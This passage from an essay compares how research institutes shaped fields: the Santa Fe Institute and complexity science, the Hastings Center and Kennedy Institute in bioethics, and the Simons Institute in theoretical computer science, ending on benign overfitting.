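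The institute's scientists gave conflicting replies. Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggerated claims. Bak said other sandpile experiments had confirmed the model. Kauffman shared some of Maynard Smith's concern, but said his own simulations were almost always attempts to explain something in the real world. Gell-Mann defended the study of complex systems but said it did not need the "new fundamental force" that Kauffman hoped to find, because known physics already allows order to form.

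Others conceded the main point. Mitchell doubted that a unified theory would be useful. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate physicist on the institute's board, thought that some principles apply very widely but warned against expecting them to work at every level of nature. Doyne Farmer, a physicist on the institute's external faculty, likewise wrote in *The Second Law of Organization* that anything resembling a broad theory still awaited major breakthroughs.

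Horgan concluded that without a unified theory the institute would be just another place where researchers use computers to work on problems in their own fields. He had good reason to doubt the theory, but he underrated the value of a meeting place for researchers who are in a minority at their home institutions. They can learn from each other even if no law covers both forests and markets.

### The turn to narrower theories

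Li Vigni writes that the institute officially abandoned the general theory after Horgan's article, and that its trustees and scientific advisers reorganised it and excluded some people. The article may have hastened a change that was already likely, since several of Horgan's harshest sources were insiders. But the change of president was not a response to the article, because Edward Knapp had already announced that he planned to leave in March 1995 (Santa Fe Institute, 2016).

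Knapp's successor, the microbiologist Ellen Goldberg, told Dillon that many of the accusations were wrong but that scientists at the institute had sometimes answered detailed questions with "hand-waving". Goldberg let researchers write their own grant applications, which senior members had previously written for them, and encouraged work with experimenters. In a 1996 call for postdoctoral researchers, the institute promised special consideration to applicants who planned to collect data or do experiments elsewhere.

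The institute's scientists turned to theories of particular phenomena, such as contagion, ageing, animal metabolism, the growth of cities, and robustness (a system's ability to withstand damage). These topics still crossed disciplines but were narrow enough for specialists to check the results. Horgan remained unconvinced. RealKM's *Can engineers and scientists ever master "complexity"?* lists the points he hoped to make years later at the launch of a complexity centre at Stevens Institute of Technology, where he worked. The first was that researchers had never agreed on what complexity is.

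### The spread of complexity centres

Li Vigni conducted 198 interviews with 170 people in Europe and the United States, 115 of whom were complexity scientists. The rest included support staff, journalists and policymakers. Li Vigni also visited about a dozen laboratories and read institutional archives, including 40 issues of the Santa Fe Institute's bulletin. Most of the interviews centred on Santa Fe and the Complex Systems Institute in Paris, so the study is strongest on these two institutes. It may under-represent people who learned a method there and then returned permanently to their own disciplines.

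The number of complexity centres worldwide grew from a couple in 1980 to just over ten in 1994, twenty in 2001, forty in 2005 and sixty in 2010. It then levelled off, and some centres seem to have closed. Li Vigni thinks the success of network theory probably caused the boom of the early 2000s. The figures rely on an approximate list by the physicist Stephen Wolfram, so only the general trend is reliable.

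They also overstate Santa Fe's influence. Some of the centres are older than the institute. Of the later ones, some copied both its methods and its reliance on private donors. Others copied the methods but used public money or put experimenters alongside the theorists. Still others adopted "complex systems" as a convenient label for a mixed team. At the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems in Dresden, the idea of complexity comes from statistical physics, where researchers were using the term in the 1970s. Scientists at public centres of this kind often know little about Santa Fe, and some look down on it.

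Grants also encouraged researchers to use the label. The European Commission spent more than €100 million on complex systems between 2004 and 2015, and one of its project officers told Li Vigni that some applicants claimed to use ideas from the field when they didn't. Other researchers avoided the label. A biophysicist in Cologne recalled colleagues refusing to put "complexity" in a project title because it was "too oversold".

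Only 6 of the 115 complexity scientists still believed that complexity was a separate discipline. Five of those six were what Li Vigni calls scientific entrepreneurs, people who actively seek funds and build institutions for the subject. Most of the others described complexity as an approach, a perspective or an umbrella. The doctoral and postdoctoral researchers Li Vigni met on laboratory visits had come for a technique, a specialty or a particular scientist, and none gave the study of complexity itself as their reason.

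In a 2020 article, Li Vigni had already judged that the attempt to found a discipline had failed. Complexity science had fame, money and dozens of centres, but lacked standard textbooks, widespread degrees and a recognised profession. This judgment is convincing if the founders are measured against their own ambition. They may still have left a field in the looser sense, and parts of their work may have become established under other names.

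### What the institute started and what it adopted

Most of the methods associated with the institute are older than it is. Li Vigni makes one exception, for Langton's version of agent-based modelling, in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules and interact. Holland is famous for genetic algorithms, which improve solutions to a problem by copying, combining and altering the best ones, but he published a book on them in 1975, before the institute was founded. The blog post *salon des refuses foundational papers of complexity* (2024) argues that many of the papers in the institute's "foundational" collection did not start the lines of research that led to today's complexity science.

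The institute probably helped agent-based modelling spread through the social sciences. Santa Fe Institute's *Agent-Based Modeling* traces the method to the Manhattan Project and the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Researchers linked to the institute then built two models that many others learned from. One was an artificial stock market whose simulated traders revise their forecasting rules as they learn which ones work. The other was Sugarscape, in which simulated people move around a grid gathering sugar. People well outside the institute also used Langton's software, Swarm. It and a similar program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had uses ranging from industrial production to school lessons and military planning.

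In economics, the institute gave critics of equilibrium models a meeting place and early salaries. German presents complexity economics as a frequently cited remedy for the faults of conventional theory, but this is the institute's own assessment, and a frequently cited alternative could still be a minority view within economics. Dillon adds that the early collaborations changed ideas and also opened new career paths for physicists.

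The institute contributed to network science, the study of how patterns of links affect a system, but sociologists had already been studying social networks for decades. Mark Newman, a physicist, came to Santa Fe as a postdoctoral researcher in 1996 and stayed on as a research professor. Newman told Dillon that he first read the main sociological works on networks, then found a sociologist to work with who could warn him about dead ends and problems that others had already solved. The mathematician Duncan Watts, another leading figure, was also affiliated with the institute. The institute gave such researchers time and collaborators when most departments would not have known where their work fit.

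Research on cities is the best example of work that grew at the institute itself. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and three co-authors reported that many features of a city follow the formula Y = cNᵇ, where Y is the quantity of interest, N is the city's population and c is a constant. For measures of wealth and innovation, the exponent b was about 1.2, so a city twice as large has about 2.3 times as much in total and 15% more per person. For infrastructure such as electrical cable, b was about 0.8, so the larger city needs about 13% less per person. The institute later received a grant from the Gates Foundation to collect standardised data on more than 7,000 slums. *Soup to nuts* (Vittitow, 2013) announced this as the first collection of its kind.

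Computational epidemiology, which simulates the spread of disease through populations, owes less to Santa Fe directly. Li Vigni credits it to a few physicists, experts on networks and statistical physics, who moved into public health in the 2000s. They modeled their work on weather forecasting and aimed to predict epidemics in real time. Public health officials were reluctant to accept them at first, but some of the physicists won recognition after their forecasts did well and the two groups got to know each other. Complexity research gave these physicists tools and a way out of physics, but they became epidemiologists because people who worked on epidemics accepted them.

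### Money and programmes today

The institute is now richer than at almost any time in its history. ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute*, a summary of its tax filings, shows expenses of $17.0 million in 2024 and net assets of $84.4 million, more than three times the 2013 figure. Its income varies widely from year to year. Contributions from 2019 to 2024 totaled about $134 million, three quarters of it in 2021 and 2024. In 2022 and 2023 the institute spent more than it took in.

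The institute has avoided depending on a university, but it relies especially on a few wealthy donors who also help to govern it. Bill Miller, a former chair of the board, paid for the president's professorship, a programme for unusually speculative research and a second campus, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Bill Miller III*. Ian McKinnon and his wife Sonnet gave $2.5 million for education in 2015. Grantable's *Santa Fe Institute*, which compiles grants from foundations' tax filings, lists another $2.8 million from the McKinnon Family Foundation between 2019 and 2024. The trustees elected Ian McKinnon chair of the board in April 2025.

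The institute's basic design has changed little since the 1990s. The Santa Fe Institute's *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship*, a call for researchers starting in 2027, lists 21 postdoctoral researchers, 10 resident faculty, more than 100 external faculty and about 1,000 visitors a year. Fellows choose their own research and stay for up to three years. The institute also runs free online courses and still holds its summer school, next scheduled for June 2027.

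### Results on the five tests

| Test | Result for complexity science | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training elsewhere | Partial pass | Other centres run summer schools and some master's courses, but doctoral programmes are rare and no course covers all the specialties |
| Jobs elsewhere | Mostly a fail | Employers usually hire for a home discipline |
| Independent journals and societies | Pass | European researchers organised their own scientific society, and network and city research appears in general science journals |
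| Outside users | Pass for particular methods | Public health officials, companies and military planners have used models from the field |
| Open disagreement | Pass on theory, doubtful on method | Critics of the general theory kept or gained posts, but nearly everyone builds models |

Complexity research would survive if the Santa Fe Institute closed, because other institutions already host and fund much of it. But it would survive mostly as parts of physics, ecology, economics and public health. The institute has not created a self-contained school of thought, since most of its affiliates publish and make their careers in their own disciplines.

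The failure on jobs matters most, and it fits Ben-David and Collins's theory. The institute was good at attracting people whose interests no longer fit their departments, but it could not create jobs for them elsewhere. Newman told Dillon in 2001 that, after five years, his time there was almost up. A researcher in that position had to persuade a physics department that the work was still physics, or a sociology department that it had become sociology. Even the forty professorships in the original plan would not have solved this, because they would all have been in Santa Fe.

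The institute tolerated disagreement better than its critics might have expected. Crutchfield, who had helped to undermine the edge-of-chaos idea, later took a full-time post there. Mitchell, who had told a national magazine that a unified theory would not be very useful, was a professor there in 2024. A researcher could therefore reject the founders' central claim and still have a career at their institute. Rejecting their methods would be harder, because the current call for fellows requires strong quantitative and computational skills, which rules out most of the archaeologists and sociologists who might doubt that simulation is the right way to study society.

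## The Hastings Center, the Kennedy Institute and bioethics

Bioethics had two founding institutes, and hospitals, courts and medical schools soon wanted their work, whereas complexity research had one famous founding institute and little steady demand for its work. Two neighbours founded the Hastings Center, a standalone institute, in a New York suburb in 1969. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971, belongs to Georgetown University in Washington. Because the two took up the same subject in the same country at almost the same time, comparing them makes it easier to see the advantages and disadvantages of belonging to a university.

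### The Hastings Center

Daniel Callahan finished a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard with little wish to become a professor. In an essay for the Hastings Center's fiftieth anniversary, he recalled complaining that his teachers ignored the question of how to live well. One of them told him that philosophers no longer did that kind of thing. He worked as a magazine editor and then won a Ford Foundation grant to write a book about abortion, which drew him into law, medicine and social science. While writing in the library, he kept finding articles on new moral problems in medicine, and he thought that people from several disciplines should study them together. Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist in the same town, agreed, though neither man had ever run an organisation or raised money.

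The Hastings Center began on the second floor of Callahan's house in Hastings-on-Hudson. Stevens (2014), in *The History of Bioethics*, reports that its first funds were a loan from Callahan's mother. By the end of the first year it had grants from John D. Rockefeller III, the donor Elizabeth Dollard, the Rockefeller Foundation and the federal National Endowment for the Humanities. The budget doubled every year until 1974 and had reached $1 million by 1977.

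Callahan and Gaylin rejected any tie to a university and at first also refused company money. *Bioethics Centers*, an encyclopedia article, explains that no department covered their mix of philosophy, theology, law, medicine and science, and that they feared academic ties would narrow this range. The centre hired a few researchers, ran workshops and invited visiting scholars. It also started the *Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal, according to *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

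The centre could not award degrees, but a stay there could change a career. A philosopher who spent 1984 there as an associate recalled, in a comment on Callahan's essay, that the affiliation gave associates enough standing to get job offers from medical schools. A neighbour who had been looking for freelance editing work became editor of the *Report*.

### The Kennedy Institute

André Hellegers, the founder of the Kennedy Institute, was a Dutch-born obstetrician and a Catholic with a strong interest in ethics. He thought the moral questions of reproductive medicine needed sustained scholarship, and that doctors were leaving them to occasional conferences. In 1970 he took the idea to Georgetown's president, and together they approached the Joseph P. Kennedy, Jr. Foundation, which gave $1.35 million. The institute was originally called the Joseph and Rose Kennedy Institute for the Study of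 Human Reproduction and Bioethics.

Sargent Shriver, who chaired the institute's advisers, described its first months in a letter for the Kennedy Foundation (1972). Five ethicists were already at work, four paid by the foundation and one by Georgetown. Four of the five were Roman Catholics and the other was a Mennonite. Shriver explained that the institute had started with the people it could reach and was urgently looking for Protestant and Jewish scholars. He was unsure whether it was "premature to speak of there being a field". According to Muehlhauser, the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

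The Kennedy Institute's most original early work was on reference tools. Relevant articles were scattered across journals of philosophy, theology, law and medicine, and before computers a newcomer had no easy way to find them. Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics*, an exhibition for the institute's fiftieth year, dates the first bioethics library to 1973. The librarians then compiled a regular bibliography, and in 1978 they opened an electronic database. The *Encyclopedia of Bioethics*, which Warren Reich edited, came out the same year and defined more than 300 terms and topics. Readers could now look up what belonged to bioethics in a reference work produced at Georgetown.

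The university also let the institute do things that Callahan and Gaylin had given up. The institute established professorships, ran a degree programme with the philosophy department and, from 1975, taught an annual intensive course, at first for health professionals and later for chaplains, policymakers and others. Even with a university host, its finances were unsteady until Edmund Pellegrino, its director in the 1980s, stabilised them.

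### The Belmont Report and the four principles

In 1972 Americans learned that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left many poor Black men with syphilis untreated so they could study the disease. Two years later Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects. It was weaker than the body senators had proposed in 1968, since it could only make recommendations and would last four years. But Congress also gave it the unusual task of identifying the ethical principles that should govern such research.

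Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, was the main author of the Belmont Report of 1978. It has three principles, each with a practical requirement. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent. Beneficence, the duty to do good, requires them to weigh risks against benefits. Justice requires them to choose subjects fairly, so a risky study that recruited only prisoners because they were easy to find would be wrong even if every prisoner agreed to take part.

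Beauchamp and his colleague James Childress applied the same approach to medicine as a whole in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). They listed four principles:

- respect for autonomy, or people's right to make their own decisions
- nonmaleficence, the duty not to cause harm
- beneficence
- justice, which includes the fair sharing of benefits and burdens

If a competent patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, beneficence favours giving it and autonomy favours respecting her refusal. No principle automatically outranks the others, so the people involved have to decide which matters more in each case. A Catholic nurse and an atheist surgeon can discuss this without agreeing on why any of the principles is binding. Both critics and supporters call the approach "principlism".

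Beauchamp and Childress's book appeared as medical schools were starting to require courses in ethics. The historian Robert Baker, quoted by Muehlhauser, cites a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools. Of the 94 that replied, none required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught none. In 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course during the first two years. While no school required one, publishers had no market for textbooks and produced none. When schools began to require courses, the book was available, and a generation of doctors learned to discuss ethics in its terms.

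### Courts and hospital committees

Hospitals acquired ethics committees partly because of a judicial mistake. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court gave the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, who was permanently unconscious, the right to have her ventilator withdrawn, provided that a hospital ethics committee was consulted. Heitman (1995), in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, explains that the judges took the idea from an article by the physician Karen Teel and wrongly assumed that most hospitals already had such a committee. They also asked the committee to decide a medical question, whether the patient might recover, instead of an ethical one.

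Robert Veatch, who later directed the Kennedy Institute, advised on the Quinlan case, and in 1977 the Hastings Center held a conference on what hospital ethics committees should do. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended that hospitals adopt procedures for decisions about patients who could not decide for themselves, and suggested committees as one way to do this.

Baker reports that 4.3% of larger hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983 and that 60% of hospitals had one in 1985, but the figures come from different surveys. Stuart Youngner and colleagues produced the first for the presidential commission, which printed their results in *Hospital Ethics Committees*. They counted a committee only if it could take part in an individual case before doctors made a final decision about life support. An association of patient representatives produced the second, and its figure for 1983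 was much higher than 4.3%.

| Survey | Hospitals | Year | Share with a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential commission | 400 with more than 200 beds | 1982 | 4.3% |
| Presidential commission | 202 with 200 beds or fewer | 1982 | 0% |
| Patient representatives | Those that replied | 1983 | 26% |
| Patient representatives | Those that replied | 1985 | 60% |

The share therefore probably slightly more than doubled in two years, which is still fast but well short of a fourteenfold rise. Even the two later surveys may not be fully comparable, because the number of non-teaching hospitals with a committee fell by almost 10% between them. The longer trend is clearer. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, a more recent national survey, reports that 93% of hospitals had committees by 1999 and that 97% now have an organised ethics programme of some kind.

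Legal pressure explains much of the growth. Seven of the 17 committees that Youngner's team found were in New Jersey, and 71% of the New Jersey committees were started because of the Quinlan ruling, compared with 10% elsewhere. In 1987, Maryland passed a law requiring hospitals to have committees. Two years later, 55 of 63 hospitals surveyed there had one, compared with 29 of 114 in neighbouring Virginia. But 14 of 18 hospitals in Washington, D.C., also had one, so a state law was not the only reason hospitals formed committees.

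Doctors also came to see committees as a way to keep the government out. In 1983 federal officials declared that withholding treatment from severely impaired newborns was discrimination. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, joined a lawsuit against the rules, and in 1984 it called for voluntary ethics committees, an idea it had earlier opposed. From 1992, hospitals needed a committee or something similar for accreditation.

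The committees in the 1982 survey had reviewed only about one case a year on average, and three had reviewed none. Heitman found that members of established committees were sometimes unsure of their committee's purpose. Even so, the committees gave bioethics, unlike complexity research, a place in thousands of institutions whose main business was not research.

### Baker's explanation

Historians usually trace bioethics to new technologies, such as dialysis and organ transplants, and to research scandals. Baker objects that Europe had the same technologies and the same moral problems. He argues that bioethics began in the United States because organised medicine there had given up the subject. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical standards and made no authoritative statements. In Abbott's terms, the profession had left part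 of its jurisdiction vacant, and judges and officials who needed answers had to ask someone else. Baker compares this to Prohibition, when the ban on alcohol left a gap in the market that soft drinks filled.

Baker contrasts the United States with Britain and the Netherlands. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists had no part in any major decision. When dialysis was scarce, Britain's National Health Service limited it to younger patients without the public argument that the same shortage caused in the United States. In both countries the medical profession had kept its authority over ethics, and would-be bioethicists had to accept a lesser role.

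The contrast counts against any explanation based on technology alone, but it is a weak test of Baker's own explanation, because he chose the two countries himself and they differed from the United States in other ways. A national health service can ration treatment by administrative decision, whereas Americans took many such disputes to court. American foundations may also have been more willing to pay philosophers to study medicine, which would have produced much the same contrast.

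The dates are another difficulty for Baker's theory. The AMA adopted its policy in 1903, and nobody filled the gap for sixty years. The gap must have mattered only once ventilators, transplants and scandals had raised questions that individual doctors could not settle privately, so the theory still depends on the technologies as a trigger.

Doctors did not give up control willingly, either. The historian David Rothman, whom Stevens cites, describes how surgeons, geneticists and psychiatrists fought the proposal for a national commission. This is compatible with Baker's account if medical leaders neglected the work of ethics but didn't want anyone else to do it. Some doctors did ask for help. In 1957 a congress of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII when they might stop trying to resuscitate a patient, and at a medical ethics conference in 1966 a speaker urged doctors to work with clergy.

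### The difference that early grants made

The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian Judith Swazey, who interviewed many of the founders of bioethics, think it highly likely that the field would have been "stillborn" without early grants from foundations and federal agencies. Muehlhauser estimates that these grants totaled $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without this funding, but he based his account on a few published histories, some of which he only skimmed, and warns that it could be substantially wrong.

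Some of these developments would probably have happened anyway. In 1971 the Catholic hospitals of Canada recommended ethics committees in a handbook on church teaching. Teel proposed them in 1975, and Massachusetts General Hospital had set one up by the time of the Quinlan ruling. Judges would still have faced cases like Quinlan's, and the Tuskegee scandal would have led to some regulation of research. "Stillborn" therefore seems too strong if it refers to ethical oversight of medicine.

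The claim is more plausible if it refers to bioethics as an occupation. The commission needed someone to write down principles, and Beauchamp was available because the Kennedy Institute already employed him to think about such questions. Medical schools needed a textbook, and two people had written one because they had been paid to work in the same building. Without the grants, doctors, lawyers and clergy might have divided the work among themselves, and few people would have called themselves bioethicists. Baker's theory explains why outsiders were needed, and the grants help to explain why these particular people were the first to do the work.

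An institute's founders can't count on getting money to train experts just when a commission needs them. Nobody was ready to consult such experts ten years earlier, and the commission might have finished its work without them if the money had come ten years later.

### Potter's rival bioethics

Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer researcher in Wisconsin, used the word "bioethics" in the early 1970s for an ethics of human survival that would connect health with the natural environment. It would have covered pollution and population as well as the treatment of patients. The Kennedy Institute used the word for moral dilemmas in medicine and biomedical research, and within a few years nearly everybody used it that way.

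Stevens links the outcome to the kind of work each meaning of "bioethics" invited. Potter's version was close to the environmental movement and implied criticism of powerful institutions. Georgetown's version suited people who wanted to build a profession because it offered limited questions and a recognisable group of clients, such as doctors who needed prompt advice about an unconscious patient. Potter's version offered no comparable service to a particular employer.

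Georgetown also controlled the reference works. Its library, bibliography and encyclopedia all used "bioethics" in the medical sense, so anyone who looked up the word learned that sense. This was not entirely deliberate. Schütz (2023) notes in *Strategic Ambiguity* that Reich first wanted to call his book the *Encyclopedia of Medical Ethics*. In 1974 the Library of Congress created a "bioethics" category and cited an essay by Callahan, who did not much like the word.

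Callahan had some sympathy for broader questions. In 1973 he launched a second journal, *Hastings Center Studies*, for long, reflective articles on subjects including what the new biology meant for society. It closed in 1974 after two volumes. He later said that this kind of work had been harder to fund, and harder to keep people interested in, than practical matters such as better consent forms. Potter's idea faced the same problem, because no hospital or medical school needed to pay for work on a subject that concerned everyone in general.

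### Did the principles narrow the field?

The sociologist John Evans, who studied the American debate over human genetic engineering from the 1950s to the mid-1990s, argues that success on these terms narrowed the debate. He distinguishes "thick" debate about which goals are worth pursuing from "thin" debate about how to reach goals already taken for granted. Theologians began with thick questions, such as whether humans should redesign their descendants at all. Scientists who felt threatened by this pressed for government advisory committees, which could settle matters without a public fight in Congress. In his account, these committees no longer had the option of rejecting genetic engineering altogether.

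The four principles suited thin debate. A committee can use them to check that volunteers for a gene-therapy trial have given consent and that the risks are reasonable. They are less help to someone who thinks the whole project is a mistake. Religious groups could still have thick arguments among themselves, but had to translate them into the common vocabulary before anyone else would listen. Callahan, who had once doubted that religion had much to offer, came to regret that theologians had lost their place in bioethics, and he called principlism its "main reductionist agent".

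One defence is that a divided society needs a thin language, because a public hospital can't base its rules on Catholic doctrine or any other view that many of its patients reject. Callahan had made much the same point in his 1973 essay. He wrote that older systems such as Catholic and Jewish law could resolve hard cases because their followers shared a culture, and that bioethicists urgently needed some agreed principles to replace that shared culture. Schütz observes that principlism supplied what Callahan had asked for.

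Beauchamp and Childress have mostly had to answer a different objection, from the philosopher Bernard Gert and his co-authors, that no single moral theory connects the four principles. Annoni (2026) reviews the exchange and concludes that Gert's group was right about the missing theory but wrong to think that an account of ordinary morality could supply an ethics of medicine on its own. Gert's group wanted to work out a system of morality first and then apply it to medicine, while Beauchamp and Childress wanted to start from the urgent problems that medicine produces.

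That is a reasonable way to help a hospital, but it does not answer Evans's criticism. If doctors and scientists supply the problems, they will seldom ask whether they should be doing the work at all.

The narrowing began before Beauchamp wrote the principles, though, so they can't be its original cause. In 1971 a federal health official told the Hastings Center that administrators would not be very interested in its work unless it solved problems as well as analysing them. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health refused to renew a grant for a study of genetic technology, partly because reviewers saw an "antitechnological" bias and partly because the centre had not produced guidelines for screening agencies. The centre's leaders had also chosen to advise professionals instead of campaigning. For example, they published guidelines for mass genetic screening but stayed out of a lawsuit by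 Black organisations against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren.

The Hastings Center gave in to this pressure even though it was independent of any university. Its founders had worried about academic departments, but grant officers narrowed its agenda. Georgetown's scholars, who worked within a university, moved in the same direction, which suggests that what funders and clients wanted mattered more than an institute's legal form.

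### The two institutes in 2025 and 2026

Both institutes are still active more than fifty years after they opened. Callahan effectively ran the Hastings Center for 27 years under changing titles, according to a successor's memoir, *What I Learned from Dan Callahan About Bioethics Writing and Leadership*. The centre has changed presidents several times since then. It remains independent, and donations typically provide 45% of its revenue, according to its *Who We Are*.

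In December 2024 the Hastings Center's board approved a five-year plan and a longer name, the Hastings Center for Bioethics. The centre's *Strategic Plan* explains that the new name should make its purpose clearer to a wide audience, and welcomes the ambiguity of "bioethics" because it keeps the centre's scope broad. In *Bioethics and Optimism at Work*, its president, Vardit Ravitsky, calls for the field to take on climate change, which Potter would also have considered part of bioethics, as well as ageing societies and artificial intelligence.

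The physician Daniel Sulmasy has directed Georgetown's Kennedy Institute of Ethics since 2021 and also holds posts in medicine and philosophy. The institute's *About the Institute* lists an Environmental Justice Commons and a Center for Digital Ethics among its newer activities. According to its *Announcements*, the institute has also refilled its Rose F. Kennedy Chair in Christian Ethics, appointing the theologian M. Therese Lysaught. A professorship can pass from one holder to the next, which gives a subject more permanence than a three-year fellowship does. The appointment also shows that theology still has a place in bioethics, though it has lost influence there.

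### Bioethics on the five tests

| Test | Result for bioethics | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training elsewhere | Pass | More than sixty master's programmes by 2003, and required courses in most medical schools from the 1980s |
| Jobs elsewhere | Pass | Medical schools and university centres employ bioethicists as such |
| Independent journals and societies | Pass | The *Hastings Center Report* is now one of several journals, and other universities run their own centres |
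| Outside users | Strong pass | Nearly all American hospitals have ethics programmes, and research rules draw on the Belmont Report |
| Open disagreement | Pass, with reservations | Critics of principlism publish and hold posts, but theologians and sociologists lost influence |

Bioethics would survive if both institutes closed. *Bioethics Centers* suggests that the field may no longer need the kind of institution that created it, since ordinary university departments can now do much of the work. The early scholars all came from other disciplines, but newcomers increasingly need a degree in bioethics.

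As bioethics centres moved into medical schools, their staff had to publish in medical journals to win promotion, and many turned from moral argument to surveys and other empirical studies. Some bioethicists also take fees from the drug and biotechnology companies they are supposed to scrutinise, which the bioethicist Carl Elliott regards as a serious conflict of interest.

Bioethics has tolerated disagreement better than the criticism of principlism might suggest. In 1981 the Hastings Center gave the same award to Joseph Fletcher, who welcomed almost every new medical technology, and to Paul Ramsey, who seemed to oppose them all. Callahan attacked the field's dominant method for decades without losing his standing. Disputes tested this tolerance more severely after President George W. Bush appointed the conservative Leon Kass to chair a new bioethics council in 2001. Two members who dissented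 from its report on cloning lost their places, and the arguments became so bitter that some bioethicists feared the field would break apart. The field stayed together, and by then no single institute could have settled the dispute.

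## The Simons Institute and an existing field

Theoretical computer science already had professors, doctoral students and conferences when the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in July 2012. Researchers in the field ask which problems a computer can solve in principle, and how much time and memory the solutions need. Like Santa Fe, the institute depends on visitors and workshops, but it never had to create a field because its visitors can return to departments that hire people for this work.

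### An institute that the field asked for

In December 2009 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, asked a group of leading computer scientists what their field most needed. According to the foundation's *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing*, their first choice was a large institute for joint work on hard problems. Sampath Kannan, a theorist on the panel that later chose Berkeley to host the institute, thought most theorists were working "in isolation".

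The foundation then invited universities to compete. It offered $6 million a year for ten years, with a possible endowment afterwards, as *Simons Foundation Launches Three Math Sciences Initiatives* reported at the time. Berkeley's theorists had money and a subject before their institute opened, unlike Santa Fe's founders, who had started with famous supporters and then looked for both.

Yang (2012) wrote in the university's announcement, *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute*, that the grant would "establish the campus as the worldwide center for theoretical computer science". A member of the institute's advisory board objected in a blog post, *A Thank-You to Jim Simons* (2012), that Berkeley was already one of the great centres. A fellow blogger replied that "establish" can also mean confirming a position already won. The post adds that Cornell University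 had perhaps pioneered the idea of a centre for computing theory a quarter-century earlier.

### How a semester programme works

Researchers anywhere can propose a programme. *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals* (Kannan, 2026) gives a deadline of 15 June 2026 for programmes in the autumn of 2027 or later, so organisers have to plan at least fourteen months ahead. Most programmes last a semester, but proposers can also ask for a full year, a shorter summer cluster or, for the first time in 2026, a short intensive programme during the semester.

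The Simons Institute usually has two programmes at once, each run by a small group of organisers. A typical programme has 60 to 70 long-term participants, and others come for a few days to attend its workshops. Junior researchers can apply for fellowships that cover at least one programme, while long-term visitors must be past their postdoctoral years, according to a call from the Simons Institute (2025).

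Informal contact between researchers may be more useful than the institute's workshops. *Simons Institute Gets Another Decade* (2020), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog about the field, describes a week-long visit during which the author deliberately skipped the workshops. The author, who had worked on a losing bid from Chicago, thought the institute was at its best when strong researchers on the same programme talked, worked and socialised together.

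The institute has hardly any permanent researchers. Its first three leaders were all Berkeley computer science professors (Begany 2013, *The Future of Computing*). The director serves a renewable five-year term. The director also gets a tenured professorship in a campus department and becomes an ordinary professor when the term ends, according to an advertisement for the post, the Computing Research Association's *Director and Full Professor*.

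Because the topics come from the field and change every few months, the directors can't easily turn the institute into a school with its own doctrine. The drawback is that a subject needs some established researchers before anyone can propose a programme on it. The young researcher interested in rising groundwater would struggle to name sixty people who could spend a semester on it.

### Computation as a lens

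Richard Karp, the founding director, wanted theorists to look at other sciences through a "computational lens". Cells, markets and human organisations all process information, so a theorist can ask what problem each is solving and how efficiently. This is different from simulating a cell or a market, and it may not require a computer at all.

*A Retrospective Report of the Simons Institute Visions* (Papadimitriou, 2013) summarises talks from a symposium the institute held in May 2013. The economist Alvin Roth spoke about matching doctors to hospitals. A well-known algorithm works well when each doctor is looking for one job, but the problem becomes much harder to compute when couples need two jobs in the same city. Christos Papadimitriou, one of the institute's three leaders, described a link between evolution and a learning algorithm called multiplicative weights.

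An investor could use the multiplicative weights update algorithm to decide how much to trust several advisers. She starts by giving them equal weight, and after each round she multiplies each adviser's weight by a factor that reflects how good the advice was. In the simplest model of natural selection, the shares of gene variants in a population change in the same way. Suppose two variants are equally common and carriers of the first leave 10% more offspring. In the next generation, the first variant's share is 0.5 × 1.1 / (0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 52%. Computer scientists had already studied the algorithm closely, so biologists could use their results.

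Results in biology that came from the institute are harder to find. The institute planned a programme on evolutionary biology for early 2014, and its associate director, Alistair Sinclair, hoped that the collaborations would last. But Papadimitriou presented the evolution results in 2013, so that programme can't have produced them. Theoretical computer scientists were using the lens before the institute adopted it.

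The astronomer Joshua Bloom, who took part in one of the first two programmes, on the analysis of very large datasets, wanted ideas to pass both ways between computer science and other sciences. Bloom's team had built software that searches telescope data for exploding stars as the data arrive. Bloom told Begany that the best work at Berkeley would come from a seismologist with a question that existing theory couldn't answer, rather than from computer scientists helping a seismologist with an existing method. The institute's best-documented result began with such a question, though it came from engineers training neural networks.

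### A puzzle about perfect fits

Statistics textbooks warn that a model fitting its training data perfectly will usually predict new data badly, because it has learned the errors in the data as well as the pattern. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to break this rule. They trained deep neural networks on a standard set of images, some of them mislabeled. The networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and still predicted the labels of new images reasonably well.

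In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues write that benign overfitting "emerged as an intriguing mystery" at the institute's spring 2017 programme on the foundations of machine learning. They list five papers that other researchers wrote about it over the next two years, and then solve a simple version of the problem.

Linear regression can predict the price of a house by multiplying each of its features by a number and adding the results. If there are more features than houses, many sets of numbers will reproduce every recorded price exactly, including any errors in the records. Bartlett and colleagues studied the set whose squares have the smallest sum. They found that it can still predict new prices well if the data vary a lot in a few directions (combinations of features) and only slightly in many others. The errors are then spread across the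 minor directions, where they have little effect on the predicted price of a new house.

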